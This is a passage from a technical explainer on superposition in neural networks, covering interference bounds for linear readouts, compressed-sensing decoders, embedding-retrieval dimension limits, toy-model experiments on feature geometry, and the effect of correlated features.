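To read feature i accurately while feature j is active, rᵢ · wⱼ, the dot product of feature i's readout with feature j's direction, has to be small. The formula for a reading does not include wᵢ · wⱼ, the overlap between the two feature directions. The two dot products are equal for matched readouts, but a network's readouts can differ from its feature directions, as in the tilted French and cooking example.

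Garg and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. Start with a collection of nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, and two more, s and t, that are nearly perpendicular to all of these and to each other. Then let

wᵢ = cᵢ + 3s and rᵢ = cᵢ + 3t.

All the feature directions share the large component 3s, and all the readouts share 3t, so any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readouts. A feature's direction and its own readout have a cosine of only about 0.1. Every feature is still readable, because s is nearly perpendicular to all the readouts and t to all the feature directions. As a result, rᵢ · wᵢ is close to 1, and rᵢ · wⱼ is close to 0 when i ≠ j.

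This arrangement multiplies small leftover overlaps with s and t by 3 or 9, and the proof needs 256 times as many dimensions to keep the total error within ε. The readouts also have a length of about 3.2, so they magnify noise by the same factor. Garg and colleagues prove that if the feature directions and readouts must all have lengths close to 1 and the error must be very small, each readout nearly coincides with its feature direction and different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the usual picture. We therefore can't conclude from crowded feature directions alone that a trained model has heavy interference. We also need to know how the model reads the features.

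### Guarantees for a typical input

The k² requirement arises because one set of directions must work for every possible set of active features. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 features from 100,000, and almost none of them will occur in a network.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a preprint from September 2026, fixes the active set in advance and then draws the directions at random. In the absence of noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

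d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2N / δ).

The number of dimensions needed now grows linearly with k. For N = 100,000, k = 20, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, about 2,700 dimensions are enough, compared with 74,000 for the guarantee that covers every set. The active values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as it is independent of the directions.

The proof bounds the chance that a single reading is off by more than ε and adds up these chances over the N features. Noise also counts toward the tolerance ε, so a layer with heavy interference can tolerate less noise. Vompa also ran simulations with 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. As failures became rare, their frequency approached the normal-distribution estimate used in the example above.

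Vompa notes that the scaling matches a 2021 result by Thomas and colleagues in hyperdimensional computing. It is consistent with the k² bound because a given set of directions can work for nearly all active sets and still fail on some, as the 4,096-dimensional example does. The guarantee would apply to a language model only if its active features were unrelated to how their directions overlap. Training shapes the directions in response to which features occur together, which could make the interference smaller or larger than in the random case. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

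### A low R² can hide a readable feature

The errors above are absolute distances from the true value. Researchers who test readouts often report R² instead, which compares the error with the feature's variance. A rare feature has little variance, so a readout with a small absolute error can still have a low R².

Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, that they all have variance σ², and that there is no noise. Shi and colleagues show that the squared errors of any linear readouts, summed over all N features, are at least σ²(N − d). Perfect readouts would make the table of rᵢ · wⱼ equal to the N × N identity, but rank is again the limit, because a table of rank d can match the identity in only d dimensions. Dividing by Nσ² shows that the average R² can't exceed d/N, however sparse the features are.

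Matched readouts usually have a larger error than the best linear readouts. For the pentagon of five directions in a plane, each matched readout has a squared error of 1.5σ², while always guessing the feature's mean gives an error of σ². Shortening every readout to two fifths of its length reduces the error to 0.6σ², the lowest average error that linear readouts can achieve. The shorter readouts underestimate each feature but pick up less from the others. For N directions spread as evenly in d dimensions as the pentagon's are in the plane, the error of matched readouts is N/d times that of the best linear readouts.

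In the example with 100,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, the best average R² is therefore about 0.04, and matched readouts have an R² of about −23. Matched readouts score this low because each feature is active in only one input in 5,000, so its variance is about 0.0002, far less than the squared error of 0.005. That error is still small compared with the gap between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive features almost perfectly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn that a linear probe can score low even when the feature is present.

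### What ReLU adds

A ReLU neuron has a built-in threshold, which is a nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues calculate its exact effect for two features stored in a single dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They are stored in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂.

For a linear readout, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and h has variance 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is 1/2. This value doesn't depend on p because a linear readout of f₁ is wrong whenever f₂ is active, and making both features rarer reduces the error and the variance of f₁ in proportion.

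Now read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readings fail only when both features are active, since h is then 0 and both read as absent. This happens with probability p², so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

This value is 0.89 when p = 0.1 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer, so one dimension then holds two usable features.

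The layer could instead store f₁ perfectly and drop f₂, always reading it as 0, with an average squared error of p. Storing the two features in opposite directions gives a total error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below 1/2. If the layer drops f₂ but reads it as its mean instead of 0, the error is p(1 − p), and sharing has a lower error only when p is below 1/3.

The same effect occurs with the previous section's three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, but it causes a different kind of failure. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table gives the matched readings for features that can't be negative.

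| Feature values | Matched readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact whatever the feature's value. When two features are equally active, each reads at half its true value and the third correctly reads zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, so no decoder can recover their values.

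Both arrangements avoid positive overlaps, which ReLU would let through. Among many random directions, about half of the overlaps are positive. A negative bias can remove the interference they cause, but it lowers the readings of active features by the same amount. If features are either 0 or 1, the next layer can easily correct this. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a bias of −0.5 takes nearly all inactive readings to 0 and leaves active ones near 0.5, which the next layer can double. If features vary in strength, the bias also erases small values.

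The k² bound still applies with ReLU, however. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to features that are either 0 or 1 and to neurons that apply a bias and any increasing function. Suppose that such a neuron's output is positive exactly when its feature is active. Because the function is increasing, the dot product must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A threshold on the dot product would then work equally well, and the proof above rules that out when d is too small. ReLU reduces the average error on sparse inputs but hardly changes how many features a layer can hold if every set of k must be readable.

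### Decoders that consider all features together

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, removes the k² factor by changing the decoder. In papers from 2006, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed that on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions are enough to recover exactly every input with at most k active features, a classical result that Garg and colleagues cite. For N = 100,000 and k = 20, k ln(N/k) is about 170, while k² ln N is about 4,600. Both figures need multiplying by constants, but the gap between them widens as k grows.

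Because the number of features N is larger than the number of dimensions d, infinitely many lists of feature values would produce the activation h. The decoder, called basis pursuit, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours sparse lists, and the true list is sparse, so with suitable directions the decoder recovers it.

Counting the possible active sets suggests where k log(N/k) comes from. There are roughly (N/k)ᵏ of them. Two inputs can be told apart only if their activations differ, and the difference between the inputs has at most 2k nonzero values. Random directions roughly preserve the length of any one such combination, with a chance of failure that falls exponentially in d. A union bound extends this to all the active sets when d is on the order of the logarithm of their number, which is k log(N/k). Directions that roughly preserve the length of every sparse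 combination have the restricted isometry property. The three directions at 120 degrees lack it because their sum is zero.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a simpler decoder that treats the features together. It finds the feature with the largest reading, estimates its value, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats the process on the remainder. Each subtraction removes the interference that the feature caused in the other readings. A fixed linear readout can't do this, because the correction depends on which features are active.

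Such a decoder takes many steps, but a single layer of neurons performs only one. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding over several layers, but it is unknown how much language models use it. If they use it, they could hold features more densely than any single-step readout would detect.

### More features, not more bits

A layer can store more features than it has dimensions without storing more information than those dimensions can hold. Shi and colleagues calculate that there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable activations if each of the d coordinates lies between −R and R and values closer together than δ can't be told apart. With unlimited precision, even one coordinate could hold any amount of information, so a limit in bits always depends on precision or noise.

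Specifying which features are active takes few bits when the features are sparse. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 active features from 100,000, so specifying one of them takes about 271 bits. If every feature could be on or off independently, it would take 100,000 bits. With ten million features and 20 still active, the figure rises only to about 404 bits. At 8 bits per coordinate, 34 coordinates can hold 271 bits, but a code that compact would need an elaborate decoder. Most of the 4,096 dimensions in the example are there so that each feature can be read with one dot product.

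Feature values also lose precision. With interference of 0.07, a readout easily separates 0 from 1 but often fails to separate 0.6 from 0.7. A layer with fewer active features, or with perpendicular directions, could store finer differences in value.

### Which sets can dot products select?

Search engines face a related problem. Many store each document as a vector, turn the query into another vector, and return the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set.

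The argument uses unit vectors and requires the chosen documents to score at least 2γ higher than the rest. If two sets each contain a document the other lacks, the query for the first set must score its own document at least 2γ above the other set's document, and the query for the second set must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them fit, so there can be no more sets than that.

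For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions to select any pair of documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest vectors in retrieval research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also tested the best case by adjusting the document and query vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents could be selected or training stalled. For 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million.

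Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues dispute that extrapolation in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026). A theorem from 1985 shows that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to select every set of k documents from a collection of any size, provided the gap between the scores of selected and unselected documents can be arbitrarily small. Five dimensions are therefore enough for pairs. When they repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss instead of the InfoNCE loss that Weller and colleagues had used, training succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The steep growth in the earlier experiment was therefore largely an effect of how the vectors were trained.

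Five dimensions would be useless in practice, though. For 100 documents, the gap that the 1985 construction guarantees is below one billionth, so the slightest noise would destroy it. For large k, the best possible gap puts each score about 1/(2√k) above or below a threshold. Bangachev and colleagues show that getting within a constant factor of this gap requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of documents, and that this order is also sufficient.

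Real retrieval models fail well before these limits. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset, in which short documents list what people like and each query asks who likes a certain thing. Two of the 50,000 documents answer each query. The leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their top 100. They also failed on a version with only 46 documents, even though freely adjusted vectors had solved it in 12 dimensions. These models have at least 1,024 dimensions, so their failure must come from how they turn text into vectors.

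The same mathematics applies to features if we treat the activation as the query and the readout directions as the documents. Selecting a set of k documents then corresponds to making exactly k features read as active. Bangachev and colleagues' result implies that linear readouts with a threshold can identify every set of k active features using on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that the same task requires nearly k² log(N/k) dimensions.

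The difference is that Garg and colleagues require the activation to be a sum of fixed feature directions, while in the retrieval problem the vector for each query can be anything. They leave nonlinear representations as a question for further work. A network with nonlinear layers could in principle adjust each activation to cancel the interference in advance and still use linear readouts. But the activation for a French text about cooking would then no longer be the French direction plus the cooking direction, so the additive model would fail even though every feature could be read with a dot product.

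## Small networks trained on known features

The results so far show which arrangements of directions can work, but not whether training produces them. This is hard to check in language models because nobody has a list of their true features to compare with a candidate direction. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial inputs whose features they have chosen. Each feature's direction is then a column of a weight matrix, so an experimenter can calculate its length and its overlaps with other directions directly.

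### Compressing and rebuilding a list of features

In the main experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the input is a list f of N feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W with N columns but only d rows, where d is smaller than N. The result, h = Wf, is the additive model, with the columns of W as the feature directions. The network then rebuilds the list as

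f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, so each dot product is a matched readout. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is wᵢ · wⱼ. With no interference, every off-diagonal entry would be zero.

The list b holds one bias for each feature. If the network drops a feature, the best bias is the feature's mean, since that is the best constant guess.

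Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which reflects that some features are more useful than others for a network's task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, the loss of the linear network is proportional to

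Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Take two features of importance 1 in a single dimension, and let s be the sum of their squared lengths. The loss is then 1 + (1 − s)². Its minimum is 1, at s = 1, however the network divides the dimension between the features, so sharing it is no better than dropping one feature. If one feature is more important, dropping the other is strictly better than sharing. Linear networks therefore keep the d most important features at every level of sparsity.

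With the ReLU, sparsity affects how the network represents features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the five most important, as the linear version did. As the features became sparser, pairs of less important features began to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and eventually all the features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

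### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest example has five features of different importance in a plane. Elhage and colleagues show the result at three levels of sparsity:

- At 0%, the two most important features have perpendicular directions and the other three are missing.
- At 80%, the four most important features form two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines, and the fifth is missing.
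- At 90%, all five features are present, as a pentagon.

The ReLU removes the negative interference within an opposite pair, but not the positive interference between neighbours in the pentagon. Training reduces the effect of this positive interference with a slight negative bias, and makes the feature directions slightly longer to compensate for the bias lowering an active feature's output.

The higher the sparsity, the less often features are active at the same time. With five features at 80% sparsity, 39% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two, compared with 20% at 90% sparsity. Errors on inputs with a single active feature therefore count for more as sparsity rises, which favors arrangements that handle those inputs well.

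### Dropping, sharing or dedicating

Elhage and colleagues isolated the choice between these outcomes by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second feature's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They mapped which arrangement training reaches and called the map a phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

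The network's three obvious options are to drop the second feature, to drop the first and give its dimension to the second, or to store the two in opposite directions. We can find the boundaries between these options by comparing their losses, leaving out biases for simplicity.

Dropping the second feature costs its importance times its mean square, which is I × p/3. In the opposite arrangement, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The activation is then f₁ − f₂, and both readings are too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. When I is at most 1, sharing therefore beats dropping the second feature if

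p < 2I / (1 + I).

When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first (I = 0.1), it is worth storing only if each feature is active less than 18% of the time. Above that limit, the network drops the second feature. For I = 10 the limit is the same, but the network drops the first feature instead.

Each arrangement's loss varies smoothly with p and I, but the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 at the boundary, where the two losses cross. Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries both in their calculation and in the trained networks. They also found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions.

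Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a comment published with the paper, and found a fourth arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best network gives them nearly the same direction, with a weight of about 1/√2 each, so that both readings equal the average of the two values. For equally important features, this arrangement has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's loss of p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that at some boundaries in the diagram, the best weights change smoothly with sparsity rather than jumping.

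Changing how often a single feature occurs has a similar effect. Five equally important features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. The other four directions move away from a feature if it becomes more frequent and closer to it if it becomes rarer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement drops it and places the other four in two opposite pairs.

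Training often misses these best arrangements. In two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent (the usual training method, which improves the weights in small steps) had trouble moving from one arrangement to another. The clean pentagons and pairs are therefore a more reliable guide to the best arrangement than to the result of a single training run.

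### Fractions of a dimension

In experiments with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, networks unexpectedly represented about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, with the features arranged in opposite pairs. The number of represented features is roughly the sum of the features' squared lengths, since a represented feature has a squared length of about 1 and a dropped one has about 0.

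Elhage and colleagues then measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. They define it as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. If all the directions have length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a fraction of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In an opposite pair, each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

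| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the others | Fraction for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 2/4) = 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |

The fractions in the trained networks clustered at these values and at 3/8. The value 3/8 corresponds to the square antiprism, a three-dimensional shape with eight corners that resembles a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The two problems are similar because, if the kept features all have length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time, minimizing the loss amounts to spreading points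 over a sphere under an unusual kind of repulsion.

Larger shapes tended to break up into smaller ones. Five electrons on a sphere form a triangle around the equator with a point at each pole. When five features take this shape, the three in the triangle have 2/3 of a dimension each and the two at the poles have 1/2 each. The pair is perpendicular to the triangle, so neither group interferes with the other. The networks had no cluster at 3/5, the fraction each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

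In every row of the table, the fractions add up to the number of dimensions. They can never add up to more, as Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved. The argument treats each row of the table WᵀW as a vector with N entries:

1. Scale row i to length 1 and call it uᵢ. Its i-th entry is |wᵢ|² divided by the length of the row, and squaring that gives exactly Dᵢ. So Dᵢ is the squared overlap between uᵢ and the i-th axis of the N-dimensional space.
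2. The table has a rank of at most d, so all the uᵢ lie in a subspace V with at most d dimensions.
3. No unit vector in V can have a larger overlap with an axis than the length of that axis's projection onto V. Dᵢ is therefore at most the squared length of the projection of axis i.
4. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span V. The squared length of a projection is the sum of the squared overlaps with these vectors. Adding up over all N axes gives the squared length of each spanning vector, which is 1, so the total is the dimension of V. This is at most d.

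The total can be less than d. The tilted French and cooking directions have an overlap of 0.6, so each has 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74 of a dimension, for a total of 1.47 out of two. Fred Zhang, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains in another comment on the paper that the total is close to d when the directions spread out evenly through the space, as they do in the regular shapes.

The number of features these networks kept grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, although the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. The earlier counts held k, the number of active features, fixed. Here each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so k grows with the total number of features, N. Elhage and colleagues apply a bound from compressed sensing to this case and find that d must be at least of order N p ln(1/p) for the network to recover every feature accurately.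 Up to a constant factor, this allows 22 features per dimension when p is 0.01, and 145 when p is 0.001.

### Sharing and kurtosis

Scherlis and his co-authors, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found an exact condition for sharing in a related network. Their network does not rebuild the list of features. It has to output a single number,

y = v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + … + v_N f_N²,

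where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of its d neurons squares the value it receives, and the network adds up the results and a bias. If N is larger than d, it can't compute y exactly.

The condition depends on kurtosis, κ, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the mean of f⁴. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, and a uniform distribution has 1.8. Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so a feature active one time in ten has a kurtosis of 18.

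Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The second sum is the loss from interference. It comes from products such as f₁f₂, which appear in the output but not in y. High kurtosis increases the loss from leaving features out but not the loss from interference.

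Two features with importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to show where the threshold comes from. Giving the neuron to one feature leaves a loss of κ − 1. If the two share it equally, the best squared length for each is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is

4(κ − 1) / (κ + 1).

This is smaller than κ − 1 exactly when κ is greater than 3. At κ = 18, the loss is 17 without sharing and 3.6 with it. At κ = 3, the two losses are equal, and the formula reduces to twice the loss of the linear network above, where sharing a dimension made no difference.

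With many features of different importance, the best network drops those below a lower threshold, gives a whole dimension to each one above an upper threshold, and gives partial dimensions to those in between. The upper threshold is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower one, where κ is the features' kurtosis, so at κ = 18 features can differ in importance by a factor of up to 8.5 and still share dimensions. When κ is 3 or less, sharing never lowers the loss, and a network with d dimensions can do no better than to keep the d most important features.

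The threshold of 3 is exact only under these assumptions. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they trained networks with ReLU or GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in place of the squaring. At low sparsity, features switched abruptly between being dropped and getting a dedicated dimension, while at high sparsity they moved gradually between the two, taking up part of a dimension along the way.

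Their comparison with the reconstruction network also shows that its tidy shapes depend on the task or the architecture. In their own network, the fractions changed smoothly without sticking at 1/2, and the features that shared dimensions formed one large overlapping group instead of separate pairs and polygons. The rule that the most important features get their own dimensions also depends on the task or the architecture, since with six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction network kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

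### Polysemantic neurons with dimensions to spare

The compressed layer in the networks described so far can be rotated without changing their output, so its individual neurons have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on that layer, which gives it a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, more and more neurons represented several features, and the same network could contain both kinds of neuron. For each sparsity level, the researchers show the best of 1,000 trained networks.

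Superposition and rotation can both produce polysemantic neurons, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) adds a third cause. In its small networks, polysemantic neurons form even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random initial weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen this overlap, for instance because of regularization (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) or noise in the neurons.

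Some features are likely to share a neuron by chance even when a layer has many more neurons than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs would share one, even though about nine tenths of the neurons would be unused.

Some polysemanticity may be avoidable, a view supported by the work of Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer. In a comment on the 2022 paper, they report that changing how they trained and initialized their toy networks made the networks monosemantic, meaning that each neuron responded to only one feature. They suggest that, in at least some limiting cases, this may not reduce performance.

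### Networks that store data points

The experiments above drew new inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the reconstruction network on a fixed set of T inputs. They used 10,000 features and usually two dimensions. Each feature was active with a probability of 0.001, so a typical input had about ten active features, and they scaled every input to length 1.

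On small datasets, the 10,000 feature directions were scattered without any clear order, but the activation vectors of the T training inputs lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had stored individual data points as if each were a feature. When the fraction of a dimension was computed for data points instead of features, it was 2/T for each point, the value expected when T points share a plane equally.

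With about 5,000 or more training inputs, five features instead formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate amounts of data, neither the features nor the data points had a clear arrangement, and the error on new inputs was higher than with less or more data. This rise and then fall in error as the dataset grows is known as double descent.

Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 training inputs instead of 5,000. Their errors on new inputs in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. In further tests with two dimensions, he found that networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the dataset. Changing the strength of weight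 decay, a penalty on large weights, did not change this threshold. Repeating one data point five times in a set of 30,000 was enough for it to displace one of the five general features.

A direction in a trained network might therefore represent one memorized example rather than a property shared by many inputs. This matters most for rare features, which superposition favours. Henighan and colleagues call their investigation very preliminary. They chose a setting that makes the effect most extreme, and they expect the account of memorization it suggests to be too simple.

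### What carries over to language models

The basic results are easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, along with Marius Hobbhahn and Spencer Becker-Kahn, replicated different parts of the 2022 experiments, several of them with new code written from a draft of the paper. Together they confirmed the sharing of dimensions, the phase diagrams and the clustering of the fractions. The Redwood team also reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. These replications rule out a programming error or an accident of one laboratory's set-up, but they all used the same kind of network.

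Elhage and colleagues expect superposition, and the mixture of polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, to occur in real networks. They are much less sure about the geometry and the course of training, and think there is a good chance that the regular shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model. Henighan and Olah later noticed that the shapes are cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

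"Toy Models of Superposition" links its results to real networks mainly by showing that the toy model's predictions fit earlier observations. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Those layers also detect more specific things, which occur less often, and the toy model predicts that rarer features share neurons more. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because neurons can also become polysemantic through accidents of initialization or because the features are rotated relative to the neurons.

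The toy model assumes much of what a study of language models would need to establish. The experimenter chooses the features, supplies them as separate numbers and makes them independent. The formula h = Wf adds up feature directions by design, so the experiment can't test the linear representation hypothesis. The network is also trained to recover every feature, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token and may need some features only roughly or not at all.

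The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the layer is too narrow to give each one its own dimension. The amount of superposition to expect in a language model depends on how often its features occur and how much each one improves the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues list estimating these two quantities among their open questions.

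## Features that tend to occur together

The toy models above mostly used independent features, so interference carried no information about the feature being read. Properties of real text are rarely independent. A page that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so if the December direction overlaps the Christmas readout, the interference usually moves the Christmas reading toward its correct value.

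### When overlap helps

Suppose feature A is 1 when a text mentions an oven, feature B is 1 when it mentions baking, and each is 0 otherwise. If 8% of texts mention both, 2% mention only an oven, and 2% mention only baking, then each feature is active in 10% of texts.

A layer with one dimension can give both features the same direction, with a weight of 0.707 each. Matched readouts then give both features the same reading, 0.5f_A + 0.5f_B. In a text with both, baking and the oven each contribute 0.5 to the baking reading, which gives the correct total of 1. In a text with only one of them, the baking reading is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low if the text mentions baking and 0.5 too high if it mentions the oven. Such texts make up 4% of the total, so the average squared error for baking is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If we removed the oven's contribution without changing anything else, the reading would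 be 0.5 too low in every text that mentions baking, and the error would rise to 0.025.

The overlap corrects the reading for baking in texts that mention both features, but adds an error in texts that mention only an oven. With these weights, it reduces the overall error when more than half of the texts that mention an oven also mention baking. If the two were independent, only a tenth would, and the overlap would raise the error from 0.025 to 0.045. The overlap also helps only because baking's own contribution is weak. If that contribution were at full strength, the reading would already be correct at 1, and the oven would raise it to 1.5.

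The best use of the single dimension depends on how often the features occur together. The table gives the squared error summed over both features, without biases.

| Arrangement | Usually together | Independent | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Opposite directions, with ReLU | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Store A, drop B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Opposite directions work best for independent features but worst for features that usually occur together, because the two features cancel out in texts that contain both.

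Because of the shared direction, the baking readout gives 0.5 for a text about oven repair, when it should give 0. Adding a bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU removes this false reading, but it also removes the true reading from texts that mention only baking, so the readout then detects baking only when it appears with the features that usually accompany it.

### Correlated sets in the standard toy model

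Elhage and colleagues tested both correlated and anticorrelated features in their 2022 networks. On any given input, the features in a correlated set were either all zero or all nonzero, though their nonzero values were drawn separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be nonzero at a time.

Where there was room, the networks made correlated features nearly perpendicular to each other, so that they overlapped with features outside their set rather than with each other. With two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, training often produced three perpendicular lines, each holding one feature from each set in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were again almost perpendicular, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. If language models do the same, the features active on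 one kind of text might interfere with each other much less than you would expect from the total number of features.

With fewer dimensions available, correlated features had directions that were closer together. Six very sparse features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon in the plane, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair merged into a single direction that encoded the sum of the two values but not their difference. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap negatively, as the last column of the table would suggest.

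Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, using a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They varied how the inputs were correlated and found that correlations constrain how the directions are arranged, and that networks trained separately on similar data develop similar patterns of interference. If features are independent and equally common, training doesn't favour placing any particular two of them next to each other.

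### Principal components

The merged direction in these experiments is a principal component. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For the oven and baking features, the first component is their sum, with a variance of 0.16, and the second is their difference, with a variance of 0.02. Storing only the sum discards the difference, which produces the error of 0.02 in the first column of the table.

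A linear network trained to rebuild its input through d dimensions keeps the top d principal components. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, work out what this means for interference. If we measure each feature from its mean, the interference in the reading of feature i is

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ − eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the part of fᵢ that the network fails to rebuild. If the features vary in only d independent ways, nothing is lost and eᵢ is zero. A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 then supplies 30% of its own reading, and the features it is correlated with supply exactly the other 70%.

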